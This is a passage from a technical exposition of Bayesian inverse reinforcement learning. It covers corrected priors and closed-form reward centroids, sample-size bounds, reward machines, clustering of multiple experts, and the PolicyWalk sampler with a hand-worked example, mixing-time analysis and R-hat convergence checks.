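Restricting rewards to a hypercube also affects experts who act randomly. In an environment with one state, two actions and β = 1, the rewards in the hypercube that fit an expert who takes each action half the time form a line segment. For an expert who takes one action a third of the time, the segment is 35% shorter. For an expert who takes one action more than 88% of the time, no reward in the hypercube fits.

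Lazzati and Metelli also show that the bias disappears for deterministic policies if one averages over all possible dynamics, but this does not help a user with a single environment.

### Corrected priors and their average rewards

Lazzati and Metelli's correction uses the form of the feasible rewards given earlier, V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] + A(s, a). They limit the sizes of the state values V and the shortfalls A instead of the rewards themselves, and place a uniform prior on all rewards that satisfy those limits. If the limits are large enough, this set contains the whole hypercube.

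For the two random models, every policy then has an equally large set of rewards compatible with it, provided the limit on A is loose enough to admit the policy. Strict optimality needs one more adjustment, because converting values into rewards shrinks volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. This factor is the determinant of I − γP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy. In the stay-or-leave example with γ = 0.9, it is 0.01 for staying and 0.1 for leaving. Lazzati and Metelli allow larger values for policies with a smaller factor, which cancels the difference exactly.

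These priors also make it easy to average over the feasible set. V varies symmetrically around zero, so it averages to zero and both terms that contain it vanish. Only the average of A remains. After rescaling, which does not affect the ranking of policies, the average rewards, or centroids, are:

- Under strict optimality, 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other actions in every visited state. In an unvisited state, each of the K actions gets 1/K.
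- Under softmax, log [π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)], the log of each action's probability relative to that of the most likely action.
- Under maximum causal entropy, log π(a|s).

The last two formulas assume that the expert visits every state. The value 1/K comes from the prior, which treats all policies in unvisited states alike. If the user weights policies unequally, each action in an unvisited state gets the combined share of the weight of the policies that take it.

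Weighting policies equally is no more neutral than weighting rewards equally, because the result depends on how the designer lists the actions. For example, adding a second, identical "stay" action to the first state would raise the prior probability of staying from 1/2 to 2/3. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a prior corrected for one environment can be biased in another. They present the corrected prior as a mathematical device for users with no domain knowledge, and do not claim that experts' rewards follow it.

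### How many demonstrations the average needs

The centroids depend only on which states the expert visits and how often it takes each action there. A learner can estimate them by counting, without sampling reward functions, using a transition model or planning. It needs to plan only when it looks for a policy in the new environment.

Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of trajectories that this takes. Let the environment have N states and K actions, and let each trajectory last at least N steps. Let p be the smallest probability, over the states the expert can reach, that a trajectory visits the state. For a strictly optimal expert,

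log(N/δ) / p

trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. (N can be replaced by the number of states the expert reaches.) For a softmax expert who takes every action with a probability of at least m, the number for an error of at most ε in every reward is

33 log²(8NK/δ) / (p ε² m).

For maximum causal entropy, the constants are 16 and 4 instead of 33 and 8. An error of ε in every reward changes the best achievable value by at most ε/(1 − γ).

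With 16 states, 4 actions, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives 58 trajectories. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the second gives 56 million. The second figure is much larger because the softmax learner has to measure the frequency of rare actions precisely, while the strictly optimal expert has to visit each state only once. The second bound is loose, since a normal approximation suggests that roughly 200,000 trajectories would be enough. The printed proof also has a gap. Its lemmas give a factor of 1/m², not 1/m, which would make the 56 million 20 times larger, although a sharper inequality for rare events should restore 1/m.

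### What a closed-form average gives up

The formulas use counts and logarithms instead of a long random walk, in which each step may require new planning. They also avoid a known problem with posterior means. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that a posterior mean can lead to a policy that contradicts the expert, because the mean includes rewards that do not fit the demonstrations. The centroid averages only rewards that fit, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that its optimal policy is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the original environment.

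In a new environment, a policy planned with the centroid mostly repeats the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with an expert who moves right for a few steps and stops. In the new grid, every arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. The policy planned with the centroid still repeated the demonstrated actions, much like a policy designed to match the expert's visits to each state-action pair as closely as possible. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that if a softmax expert visits every state, its most frequent actions remain optimal under the centroid whatever the new dynamics are.

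This can be the wrong lesson. Suppose L = 0, R = 1 and the expert goes right 73.1% of the time. Someone then swaps the exits, so that the action "right" leads to the left-hand state. The centroid gives the action "left" a reward of −1 and everything else 0, so the apprentice still chooses "right" and loses 9. Under the uniform prior on the hypercube, the average of R − L after unlimited data is 0.99, and the apprentice correctly goes to the better state. A one-off reward between −1 and 1 is too small to explain a gap of 9 in Q\*, so under this prior the lasting rewards explain the preference. The bias that Lazzati and Metelli removed helps here. A user who believes that experts care about where they end up should build that belief into the candidates, most simply by giving each state one reward.

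The average also omits the spread. In the third-exit example, an average of R = 0.5 could come from draws that are all close to 0.5 or from draws that cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A risk-neutral user needs only the average to choose a policy, but *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points to fields such as medicine, where a cautious learner needs to know how confident it can be in the reward. The omission matters more with few demonstrations. After a single "right", the observed frequency of "left" is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity, so the estimator substitutes a minimum probability chosen by the user. If that minimum is 0.01, "left" gets a reward of −4.6, and the result doesn't show that this value is based on one observation.

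### Rewards that depend on history

A reward that depends only on the agent's position cannot express "bring coffee to the office", because reaching the office should be rewarded only after a visit to the coffee machine. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses reward machines as candidates. A reward machine has a few memory states. Each time the agent meets a labelled object, the machine moves to another memory state or stays in the same one, and outputs a reward. Treating the agent's position and the memory state as a single state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again, so the softmax likelihood applies. The demonstrations must then record what the expert had encountered before each action.

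There are about 10 million possible machines with only three memory states, three labels and two possible rewards. Topper and colleagues found it useful to replace their initial uniform prior with one that favours simple machines. Under the new prior, each transition has a 3/4 probability of giving zero reward and a 3/5 probability of leaving the memory state unchanged.

They searched for the most probable machine by simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts worse candidates less and less often. They did not sample from the posterior because they saw no meaningful way to average machines. Their setting of β = 50 makes likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior would hardly matter, so they reduced the likelihood's influence and left the prior unchanged. The resulting score is no longer the posterior, and the method provides no measure of uncertainty.

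They tested it on three gridworlds, keeping the best of three runs in each:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoiding lava and drying off after water | 1,000 trajectories of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 100 of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak coffee (worth 1) or strong coffee (worth 2) | 300 of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

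The learner did better than the expert in the coffee tasks because the expert made random mistakes. It recovered the simple coffee machine exactly. In the first task, it wrongly assigned a reward to recharging while wet, because the expert had rarely been in that situation. This error did no harm because the best route in that grid avoids water, but it could do harm in another grid. The method requires the number of memory states and the possible reward values to be specified in advance. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) continue this line of work.

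Candidate rewards can also be computer programs. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward functions as code and improves them by evolutionary search. People can read and check the resulting code, but the search doesn't produce a posterior.

### Several experts with different rewards

Demonstrations pooled from several people may not all reflect the same reward. Katupilla and Lakshminath use the sampler to sort trajectories into clusters, each with its own feature weights. Their prior, a Dirichlet process, does not fix the number of clusters. A trajectory joins an existing cluster with prior probability proportional to the cluster's size, and starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant that the user sets. In a scheme known as Gibbs sampling, the sampler alternates between reassigning each trajectory given the current weights and proposing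 a small change to each cluster's weights.

They first mixed ten trajectories from an expert who seeks red objects and avoids blue ones with ten from an expert who does the opposite. After 500 sweeps through the data, the sampler had found two clusters and assigned every trajectory correctly. An earlier test with 300 sweeps had found three clusters, and they attributed the extra cluster to stopping too soon.

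The sampler separated the two experts much better than it recovered their rewards. After scaling to length 1, the recovered weights were on average 1.355 away from the true ones, close to the 1.414 between two unit vectors at right angles. A single reward fitted to all the trajectories by the maximum entropy method had a smaller error, 1.194, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

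With a third expert, who seeks black objects, the assignments were only partly right, scoring 0.58 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-seeking expert merely avoided red and behaved much like the new one, and no prior can separate experts whose behaviour hardly differs. On a second grid, with all three colours, the score was 0.48. Katupilla and Lakshminath say the sampler found three clusters in every run, but they also report that it kept merging two of them on the second grid.

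To save time, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several processors and merged the clusters after each sweep. Two processors ran 2.76 times as fast as one with no loss of accuracy. Eight ran 4.79 times as fast, but the assignment score fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusts its weights independently, and the merging step combines two clusters only if their weights agree to within one millionth, so one expert's trajectories end up in many clusters. They propose updating the weights in one place and distributing only the assignment step, but have not yet tested this.

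## Running the basic sampler, PolicyWalk

The random walk can begin once the user has chosen a model of the expert, a prior and a set of candidates. PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is the oldest sampler built for this purpose and serves as a baseline for newer ones. It adapts a general method called the grid walk. *Geometric Random Walks* (Vempala, 2005) describes a version that visits only points whose coordinates are whole multiples of a step size δ. At each step, the walk picks one coordinate and moves it up or down by δ, or stays where it is if the new point would lie outside the permitted region.

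In PolicyWalk, each coordinate of a point is the reward of one state. The posterior at a new point depends on Q\*, which normally means solving a planning problem at every step. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by storing the optimal policy from the previous point.

### The procedure line by line

With N states, K actions and demonstrations D, the sampler works as follows.

1. Pick a random reward vector r on the grid.
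2. Find an optimal policy π for r by policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of a policy and switching each state to its best action, until nothing changes.
3. Pick a neighbour r′ at random by moving one state's reward up or down by δ.
4. Under r′, compute Q^π(s, a) for every state and action. This is the value of taking action a once and following the stored policy π afterwards.
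5. If some action in some state now has a higher Q^π than the action π takes there, run policy iteration starting from π to get a new policy π′. Otherwise let π′ = π.
6. Move to r′ and π′ with probability min{1, p(r′ | D) / p(r | D)}. Otherwise keep r and π.
7. Record the current reward vector and go back to line 3.

Line 5 relies on the fact that a policy is optimal if no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the one the policy takes. If π passes this test, Q^π equals Q\* under r′, and the sampler can compute the likelihood without further planning. Otherwise, the new optimal policy usually differs only slightly from π, so a few rounds of policy iteration starting from π will find it.

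The published pseudocode returns only the last reward vector. Line 7 records every step, because a user who wants a posterior needs many draws.

### The acceptance ratio

With π_r(a|s) as the softmax probability of an action under reward r, the ratio in line 6 is

p(r′ | D) / p(r | D) = [p(r′) / p(r)] · Π π_r′(a|s) / π_r(a|s),

where the product runs over the state-action pairs in D. The constant p(D) cancels, as noted earlier. The probabilities of the observed transitions also cancel, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, because they do not depend on the reward. An implementation should add logarithms instead of multiplying. A thousand pairs with a probability of 0.25 each have a product of about 10^−602, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero.

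The softmax denominators Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)) change with the reward, so they do not cancel. But Ramachandran and Amir's published formula treats them as constant, which makes the posterior proportional to p(r) · exp(β Σ Q\*(s, a)). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this choice ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach.

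In the left-or-right example, without the denominator, each "right" multiplies a candidate's weight by exp(R), whatever L is. After ten demonstrations of "right", the candidates (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each have a probability of almost exactly 1/3, although an expert with the reward (1, 1) has no reason to prefer right. With the denominators, the probabilities are 0.757, 0.117 and 0.003. Later implementations, such as the one in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the denominators, and anyone coding PolicyWalk from the 2007 paper should do the same.

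The acceptance rule leads to the right distribution because the proposals are symmetric. Each of the 2N neighbours has a probability of 1/(2N), so the walk proposes r′ from r as often as r from r′. Once the walk visits candidates in proportion to their posterior probability, the rate of moves from r to r′ is proportional to

p(r | D) · min{1, p(r′ | D) / p(r | D)} = min{p(r | D), p(r′ | D)}.

Swapping r and r′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves in the two directions balance and the distribution stays the same.

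This argument fails if the sampler mishandles the edge of the grid. A proposal outside the permitted range has a prior probability of zero, so the walk must stay put and count the current candidate again. If the sampler instead chose only among neighbours inside the range, then with nine candidates and no demonstrations, the walk would spend 1/6 of its time at the centre and 1/12 at each corner, when it should spend 1/9 at every candidate.

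### What one step costs

While the policy is fixed, Q is a linear function of the rewards. The value of a policy satisfies V = r + γPV, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, so

V^π = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Each state's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy. Q^π(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[V^π(s′)] is therefore also a weighted sum of the rewards. Q\*, however, is only piecewise linear in the rewards. In the left-or-right example, the best value available from the start is 9L when L is larger and 9R when R is larger, with a bend where the two are equal.

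If the proposal changes one state's reward by δ, V^π changes by δ times one column of (I − γP)⁻¹. A sampler that stores this inverse matrix needs N multiplications to update V^π and up to N²K to recompute every Q^π. With 100 states and 4 actions, the total is about 40,000 multiplications, or about 1,300 if each action has at most three possible outcomes. Computing the likelihood adds at most NK exponentials, regardless of the number of demonstrations, because the sampler can store how often each state-action pair occurs.

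Repairing the policy takes more computation. Each round of policy iteration solves N linear equations, which takes roughly N³/3 multiplications, or 330,000 for N = 100. If the policy changes in only one state, a standard formula can update the stored matrix with about 2N² multiplications, or 20,000. Planning from scratch by value iteration would take even more computation than policy iteration. With γ = 0.9, each sweep over the states cuts the error by a tenth, so reducing it a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps and 2.6 million multiplications.

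How much computation PolicyWalk saves therefore depends on how often the stored policy fails the test. The conditions for a policy to be optimal are linear inequalities in r, so each policy is optimal in a region of reward space with flat sides. A small step usually stays inside that region, so the stored policy still passes.

### Five steps by hand

The nine candidates of the left-or-right example form a grid with δ = 1. The start state's reward is fixed at 0, so each of the four possible proposals raises or lowers L or R by 1. Suppose the expert has gone right ten times out of ten and the prior is uniform. The walk starts at (0, 0) with the stored policy "go left", which is optimal there because both sides have the same reward. For each proposal with a ratio below 1, the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below the ratio.

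| Step | From (L, R) | Proposal | Q^π of left, right | Stored policy | Ratio | Random number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 9 | "Left" fails; repair gives "right" | 45 | Not needed | Moves |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 9, 9 | "Right" still optimal | 0.022 | 0.41 | Stays |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | Not needed | Not needed | 0, out of range | Not needed | Stays |
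| 4 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −9, 9 | "Right" still optimal | 6.4 | Not needed | Moves |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0, 9 | "Right" still optimal | 0.155 | 0.09 | Moves |

In step 1, the probability of each "right" rises from 0.5 to 0.731, so the ratio is (0.731/0.5)^10, or about 45. In step 5, the walk accepts a less probable candidate.

The five recorded draws are (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). Their average for R − L is 1.2, while the posterior mean is 1.75, so a run this short gives a poor estimate. A longer run would also contain many repeated draws. At (−1, 1), two of the four possible proposals are out of range and the walk accepts each of the other two with probability 0.155, so it leaves about once in 13 steps.

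### The 2007 experiment

Ramachandran and Amir's main experiment used randomly generated environments with between 10 and 1,000 states. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, but they stopped it from converging fully on the optimal policy. The other planned only k steps ahead, with k slightly below the problem's horizon. They gave the sampler these experts' trajectories.

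Ramachandran and Amir compared the results with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm on reward loss (the distance between the inferred and true reward vectors) and on policy loss under the true reward. They report substantial improvements on both.

The policy loss is a more convincing result than the distance from the true reward. Demonstrations from a nearly optimal expert provide little information about the scale of the rewards, so the distance partly depends on how each method sets that scale. A posterior mean also tends to lie near the middle of the range, which keeps the distance small even when the data are uninformative. With 1,000 states, a reward of zero everywhere is only about 32 standard deviations from the truth, and the comparison does not include this baseline. Ng and Russell's algorithm was also at a disadvantage because it assumes an optimal expert. However, neither simulated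 expert followed the softmax model exactly, so PolicyWalk tolerated some error in its assumptions. The paper does not give the step size, the length of the walks or the number of demonstrations, so nobody can reproduce the experiment exactly.

Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior for a 16-state environment. They generated many rewards, kept those under which the expert produced the same trajectory, and plotted them next to the sampler's draws for two arbitrarily chosen states. The two plots looked very similar. This check is independent of the random walk, but it covers only two of the 16 rewards and compares the plots only by eye. In a stricter later check, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ran PolicyWalk and a differently built sampler on a 3 × 3 grid, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between their draws for any of the nine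 rewards.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reported less favorable results. They compared several methods on random environments and mazes, averaging over 100 runs, and started PolicyWalk from the reward that Ng and Russell's algorithm found. PolicyWalk consistently improved on this starting point, but only slightly, and on average its policies were no better than the expert's. Other starting points generally gave worse results.

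They blame a restrictive prior, but two other explanations seem at least as likely. One is that their version of PolicyWalk used the 2007 formula without the softmax denominators. The other is that the walks were too short, since the starting point had a strong effect and should no longer matter once a walk has reached its posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report, however, that 10,000 steps were enough. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, under restrictive conditions, the number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states.

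### Choosing the step size

The walk often rejects large steps because they land on improbable rewards. It usually accepts small steps, but the resulting draws are very similar. In the hand-worked example, the walk at (−1, 1) would accept a change of 2 in L with probability 0.003, compared with 0.155 for a change of 1.

Small steps make the sampler slow because a random walk keeps doubling back. Moving one reward a distance of 1 in steps of δ takes about 1/δ² moves, or 100 moves when δ = 0.1. Halving δ quadruples the number. In an environment with 100 states, each reward gets one proposal in 100, so with δ = 0.1 the walk needs about 10,000 steps even if it accepts every proposal.

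*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ran plain PolicyWalk for a million steps on a grid with only nine states because the draws were so strongly correlated. Getting the equivalent of one independent draw took 0.86 seconds of computing time with 9 states, 9 seconds with 36 and 246 seconds with 144. When Bajgar and colleagues used PolicyWalk in 2025, they replaced its undirected steps with proposals guided by the gradient of the posterior.

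Many users tune the step size by watching the acceptance rate. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) aims for about 0.4. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts the step size σ automatically during the run, by an amount

Δσ = σ (A − A\*) / √(i + 1),

where A is the current acceptance rate, A\* the target and i the number of the step. The adjustments shrink as the run goes on. The paper's text says to reduce σ when the acceptance rate is too high, which is the wrong way round. A high rate means that the steps are timid, so the sampler should add Δσ, which is then positive.

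Settings for warm-up and thinning also vary. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* runs 10,000 steps, drops the first 100 and keeps every 20th, which leaves 495 draws. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) can run 200,000 steps because its likelihood uses rankings of whole trajectories and needs no planning. It drops the first 5,000 and also keeps every 20th, leaving 9,750 draws.

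### Walking over feature weights

If the user describes rewards by feature weights w, the sampler walks over those weights, and testing a stored policy still takes little computation. Q^π is also linear in w, so once the sampler has computed the policy's discounted feature totals, each Q^π(s, a) takes one multiplication per feature. With 81 states, 4 actions and 8 features, the test takes about 2,600 multiplications.

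If the length of w is fixed, each proposal must keep that length. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1, so w lies on the surface of the unit L1 ball. Its sampler goes through the weights in pairs and shifts 0.01 from one to the other in a random direction. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 might become 0.61 and 0.39. If a weight reaches zero during a shift, its sign flips and its absolute value grows for the rest of the shift, so 0.995 and 0.005 can become 0.995 and −0.005.

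*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* fixes the Euclidean length of the weight vector instead, which makes the step simpler. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the weights and rescales the result to length 1. The chance of proposing one weight vector from another then depends only on the angle between them, so the proposals are symmetric and the acceptance rule needs no correction. Rescaling to the L1 surface would not give symmetric proposals, because points on that surface lie at different distances from the centre.

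The L1 implementation also deletes repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because the likelihood proved sensitive to pairs that occurred much more often than others. This changes the posterior as well as the sampler's behaviour. In the left-or-right example, ten demonstrations of "right" would count as one, and the probability of (−1, 1) would be 0.196 instead of 0.757. Deleting repeats makes sense if the expert always makes the same choice in a given state, because the repeats add no information. If the expert is noisy, deleting repeats discards the frequencies, so seven "rights" and three "lefts" would look like indifference.

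### Sampling the reward and the policy together

PolicyWalk requires the user to fix β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead sample it jointly with the reward. A reward and a value of β together determine a softmax policy, so each draw also contains a policy. Normally, β cannot be separated from the scale of the reward, but in their model each reward is the probability of receiving 1 instead of 0, which fixes the scale.

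Their basic sampler draws a new reward and a new β from the prior at every step, independently of the current candidate. The prior therefore cancels in the acceptance ratio, leaving the ratio of the two likelihoods. The printed pseudocode also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which would remove the prior's influence on the result, so an implementation should leave that division out.

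Independent proposals don't require choosing a step size, but they become inefficient as the number of rewards grows. In an environment with ten separate left-or-right junctions, a uniform proposal would select the best-fitting candidate for all ten once in 3.5 billion tries. A local walk can improve one junction at a time.

The second sampler also samples the sequence of rewards that the expert actually received, using a form of Gibbs sampling that alternates between this sequence and the reward function. It suits a researcher who wants to know what those rewards were, but it needs a stronger assumption about how rewards arise.

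In the comparison, both samplers used 10,000 steps and discarded 2,000. Policies from the basic sampler outperformed the softmax expert in every setting, even when the expert was close to optimal. This is possible because the learned policy always takes the best action under the inferred reward, while the expert sometimes takes a worse one. The sampler with reward sequences beat the expert less consistently. The true rewards came from the same family of priors that the samplers assumed, which gave them an advantage over the other methods.

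### Experts who plan with ready-made routines

People often choose between familiar routines instead of weighing every action. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. If the person takes a taxi when the bicycle would have been fastest, a standard learner may infer that they like sitting in taxis.

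In one extension of PolicyWalk, the expert has a set of options, which are single actions or whole routines such as "drive to my workplace". It chooses among them by a softmax over values that account for the randomness of its later choices. The learner sees only the individual actions, so the likelihood sums the probabilities of all the sequences of options that could have produced them. The sampler changes the reward and the set of options together, starts each planning problem from the previous values, and applies the usual acceptance rule.

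The published pseudocode gives the first candidate a placeholder probability of 0.5. Any long trajectory is far less probable than that, so a walk that followed the pseudocode literally would almost never leave its starting point. The first candidate's probability needs to be computed in the same way as every other candidate's.

Cundy and Filan tested their method on a simulated taxi driver in a 5 × 5 grid. Every move carries a penalty of 1, except that entering any of up to five unknown cells carries none. They count about 6.7 million possible rewards, but this counts the same set of cells once for each ordering, and there are only 68,406 distinct sets. With five trajectories and only a prior over the driver's routines, their method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while standard Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. In a related test with known routines, the probability that the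 standard method gave the true reward fell as more trajectories were added, so more demonstrations do not help when the model of the expert is wrong in this way.

The model was also applied to Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another to reach a target page. Each candidate reward was a target page, so the values for every candidate could be computed in advance, and no random walk was needed. From a player's first clicks, the program had to tell the true target from another page at the same distance. Adding routines for reaching popular pages raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%, still below that of the best earlier method, which used hand-made features of the text.

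The sum over option sequences takes the most computation. If m landmarks can each be reached by a routine from n states, up to n^m sequences may fit one trajectory. With n = 5, four landmarks give 625 sequences and ten give almost 10 million. Discarding improbable sequences early would save time, but Cundy and Filan warn that this requires great confidence in the model of human behaviour.

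## Deciding how long the chain must run

A PolicyWalk user has to decide how many early steps to discard and how many later steps to keep. The number to discard depends on the mixing time, because draws made before the chain has mixed still reflect its starting point. The number to keep depends on how similar neighbouring draws are. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem about the mixing time has such narrow conditions that in practice users have to judge a chain by its draws.

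### The 2007 mixing theorem

The theorem builds on work by David Applegate and Ravi Kannan, who began the study of sampling from log-concave densities in 1991, according to *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025). A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as with the normal distribution. Such a density has no valley between peaks that could trap a walk on one side. Applegate and Kannan's result also covers densities that are almost log-concave.

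Ramachandran and Amir quote it as follows. Let F be a positive function on a cube in n dimensions, where every coordinate lies between −d and d, and let f = log F. Suppose that for any two points x and y in the cube and any λ between 0 and 1,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M · maxᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ| and

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y) − b.

M limits how steep f is. The concavity defect b limits how far f can dip below a straight line between two of its points. The grid walk then comes within ε of the distribution proportional to F in

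O(n² d² M² exp(2b) log(1/ε)) steps.

To apply this to PolicyWalk with a uniform prior, take n = N, d = Rmax and f(r) = β Σ Q\*(s, a), summed over N observed state-action pairs. This is the 2007 formula, without the softmax denominators. The proof has four steps.

1. Choose any policy π and let f_π(r) = β Σ Q^π(s, a). This function is linear in the rewards, and it never exceeds f because no policy beats the optimal one.
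2. No Q-value is larger in size than Rmax/(1 − γ). So f is at most βN·Rmax/(1 − γ), and f_π is at least minus that amount. Hence f_π ≥ f − b, where b = 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ).
3. At a point between two reward vectors, f is at least f_π, and f_π is the weighted average of its values at the two ends. Each of those values is at most b below f, so the concavity defect is at most b.
4. Changing every reward by at most t changes each Q\* by at most t/(1 − γ), so M = βN/(1 − γ). (Ramachandran and Amir get the same order of magnitude by dividing the largest possible change in f by the size of the cube, but that does not limit the slope between nearby points.)

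If Rmax is a constant divided by N, then b does not depend on N, the factors N² and Rmax² cancel, and M² grows like N². The result is O(N² log(1/ε)), which is the bound in the theorem.

*Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Frieze and Kannan, 1999) provides a check on the polynomial part. For exactly log-concave densities, its bound on the number of steps grows like n times the squared diameter of the region divided by the squared grid spacing. The cube's diameter is 2d√n and the paper suggests a spacing of about 1/M, so the bound again grows like n²d²M². The theorem therefore assumes a particular grid. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and N = 100, the spacing should be about 0.001, and a finer grid needs more steps.

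### How large the constant is

The factor exp(2b) does not depend on N, but it changes with b. The table gives its value for a few settings, all with β = 1.

| γ | States | Rmax | Observed pairs | b | exp(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | N | 1/N | N | 20 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 0.99 | N | 1/N | N | 200 | 5 × 10^173 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1/100 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 × 10^173 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 10^1737 |

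In the first row, with 100 states, the bound is about 2 × 10^23 steps, leaving out the logarithmic factor and the constant hidden by the big-O notation. At a million steps per second, that would take more than 7 billion years.

The third row shows the effect of more data. The proof bounds a sum over observations by N times its largest term, so it covers only about one observation per state. With m observations, the defect becomes 2βm·Rmax/(1 − γ), and the bound grows exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

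The walk can move quickly even when these figures are large. In the left-or-right example with ten demonstrations, the formula gives b = 22 and exp(2b) = 2 × 10^19, yet the walk leaves its most probable candidate about once in 13 steps. The log-likelihood in this example is −10 log(1 + exp(L − R)), which is concave, so the true defect is zero.

The same holds within any region of rewards that share an optimal policy, because Q\* is linear there. A defect can arise only when the optimal policy changes, but it can then be large because Q\* is the maximum of many linear functions and therefore convex. A walk that moves in small steps may need a number of steps exponential in the depth of a valley to cross it, so a general bound must include some exponential dependence. Belloni, Liang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing*, analyse hit-and-run, a walk that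 picks a random line through the current point and can jump anywhere along it. Their upper bound contains exp(6b), which is about 10^52 for b = 20.

### The softmax denominators and the rescaling argument

The proof still holds when the missing denominators are restored. Each observation then also contributes −log Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)). The log of a sum of exponentials of convex functions is convex, so this term is concave and does not increase the defect. The limit on the slope at most doubles, so the bound is multiplied by at most 4. A Gaussian or Laplace prior restricted to the cube is log-concave, so it does not increase the defect either. The Beta prior from the 2007 paper does not meet the theorem's conditions, because its density is log-convex and infinite at the edges.

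The requirement that Rmax shrink like 1/N is a more serious restriction. If β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards by a factor of 100 changes the posterior as much as dividing β by 100 would. Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement is not really a restriction, because scaling does not change the optimal policy and the rewards can be scaled back up after the sampler has computed their mean, but scaling them up at that point does not undo the change in the posterior.

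In the left-or-right example, ten demonstrations of "right" make the candidate (−1, 1) 288 times as probable as one with L = R. If L and R must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, that ratio is only 1.10 for the best candidate. Scaling the draws back up does not restore the lost information. Multiplying β by 100 would restore the original posterior, but it would also return b to its original value.

The theorem therefore covers cases where the demonstrations can provide little information about the reward, and these cases don't require a Markov chain. Under the 2007 formula, f varies by at most b over the cube, so a user could draw rewards from the uniform prior and accept each with probability exp(f − f_max), where f_max is the upper limit from step 2. This gives exact, independent draws, each taking at most exp(b) attempts on average. For b = 20, that is about 5 × 10^8 attempts regardless of the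 number of states, far below the theorem's bound for the walk.

### Comparing several chains

Without a usable bound, the standard approach is to run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin introduced the usual statistic, R̂ ("R-hat"), in 1992. For one quantity, such as the reward of one state, and chains of n draws each, it is

R̂ = √[(n − 1)/n + V/W],

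where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chain means. If the chains have forgotten their starting points, their means nearly agree and R̂ is close to 1.

Suppose four chains of 500 draws have means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a variance of 0.04 within each chain. Then V = 0.0167 and R̂ = 1.19. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) recommends using the draws only if R̂ is below 1.01, which requires the standard deviation of the chain means to be at most about 14% of the standard deviation within a chain. The paper also recommends computing R̂ on the ranks of the draws, so that a few extreme values do not dominate. It recommends computing R̂ on the draws' distances from the median as well, to detect chains with the same centre but different spreads.

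*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the 1.01 threshold to each of the nine rewards in its small grid. Two samplers that use the gradient of the posterior met it with 1,000 draws after 100 warm-up steps.

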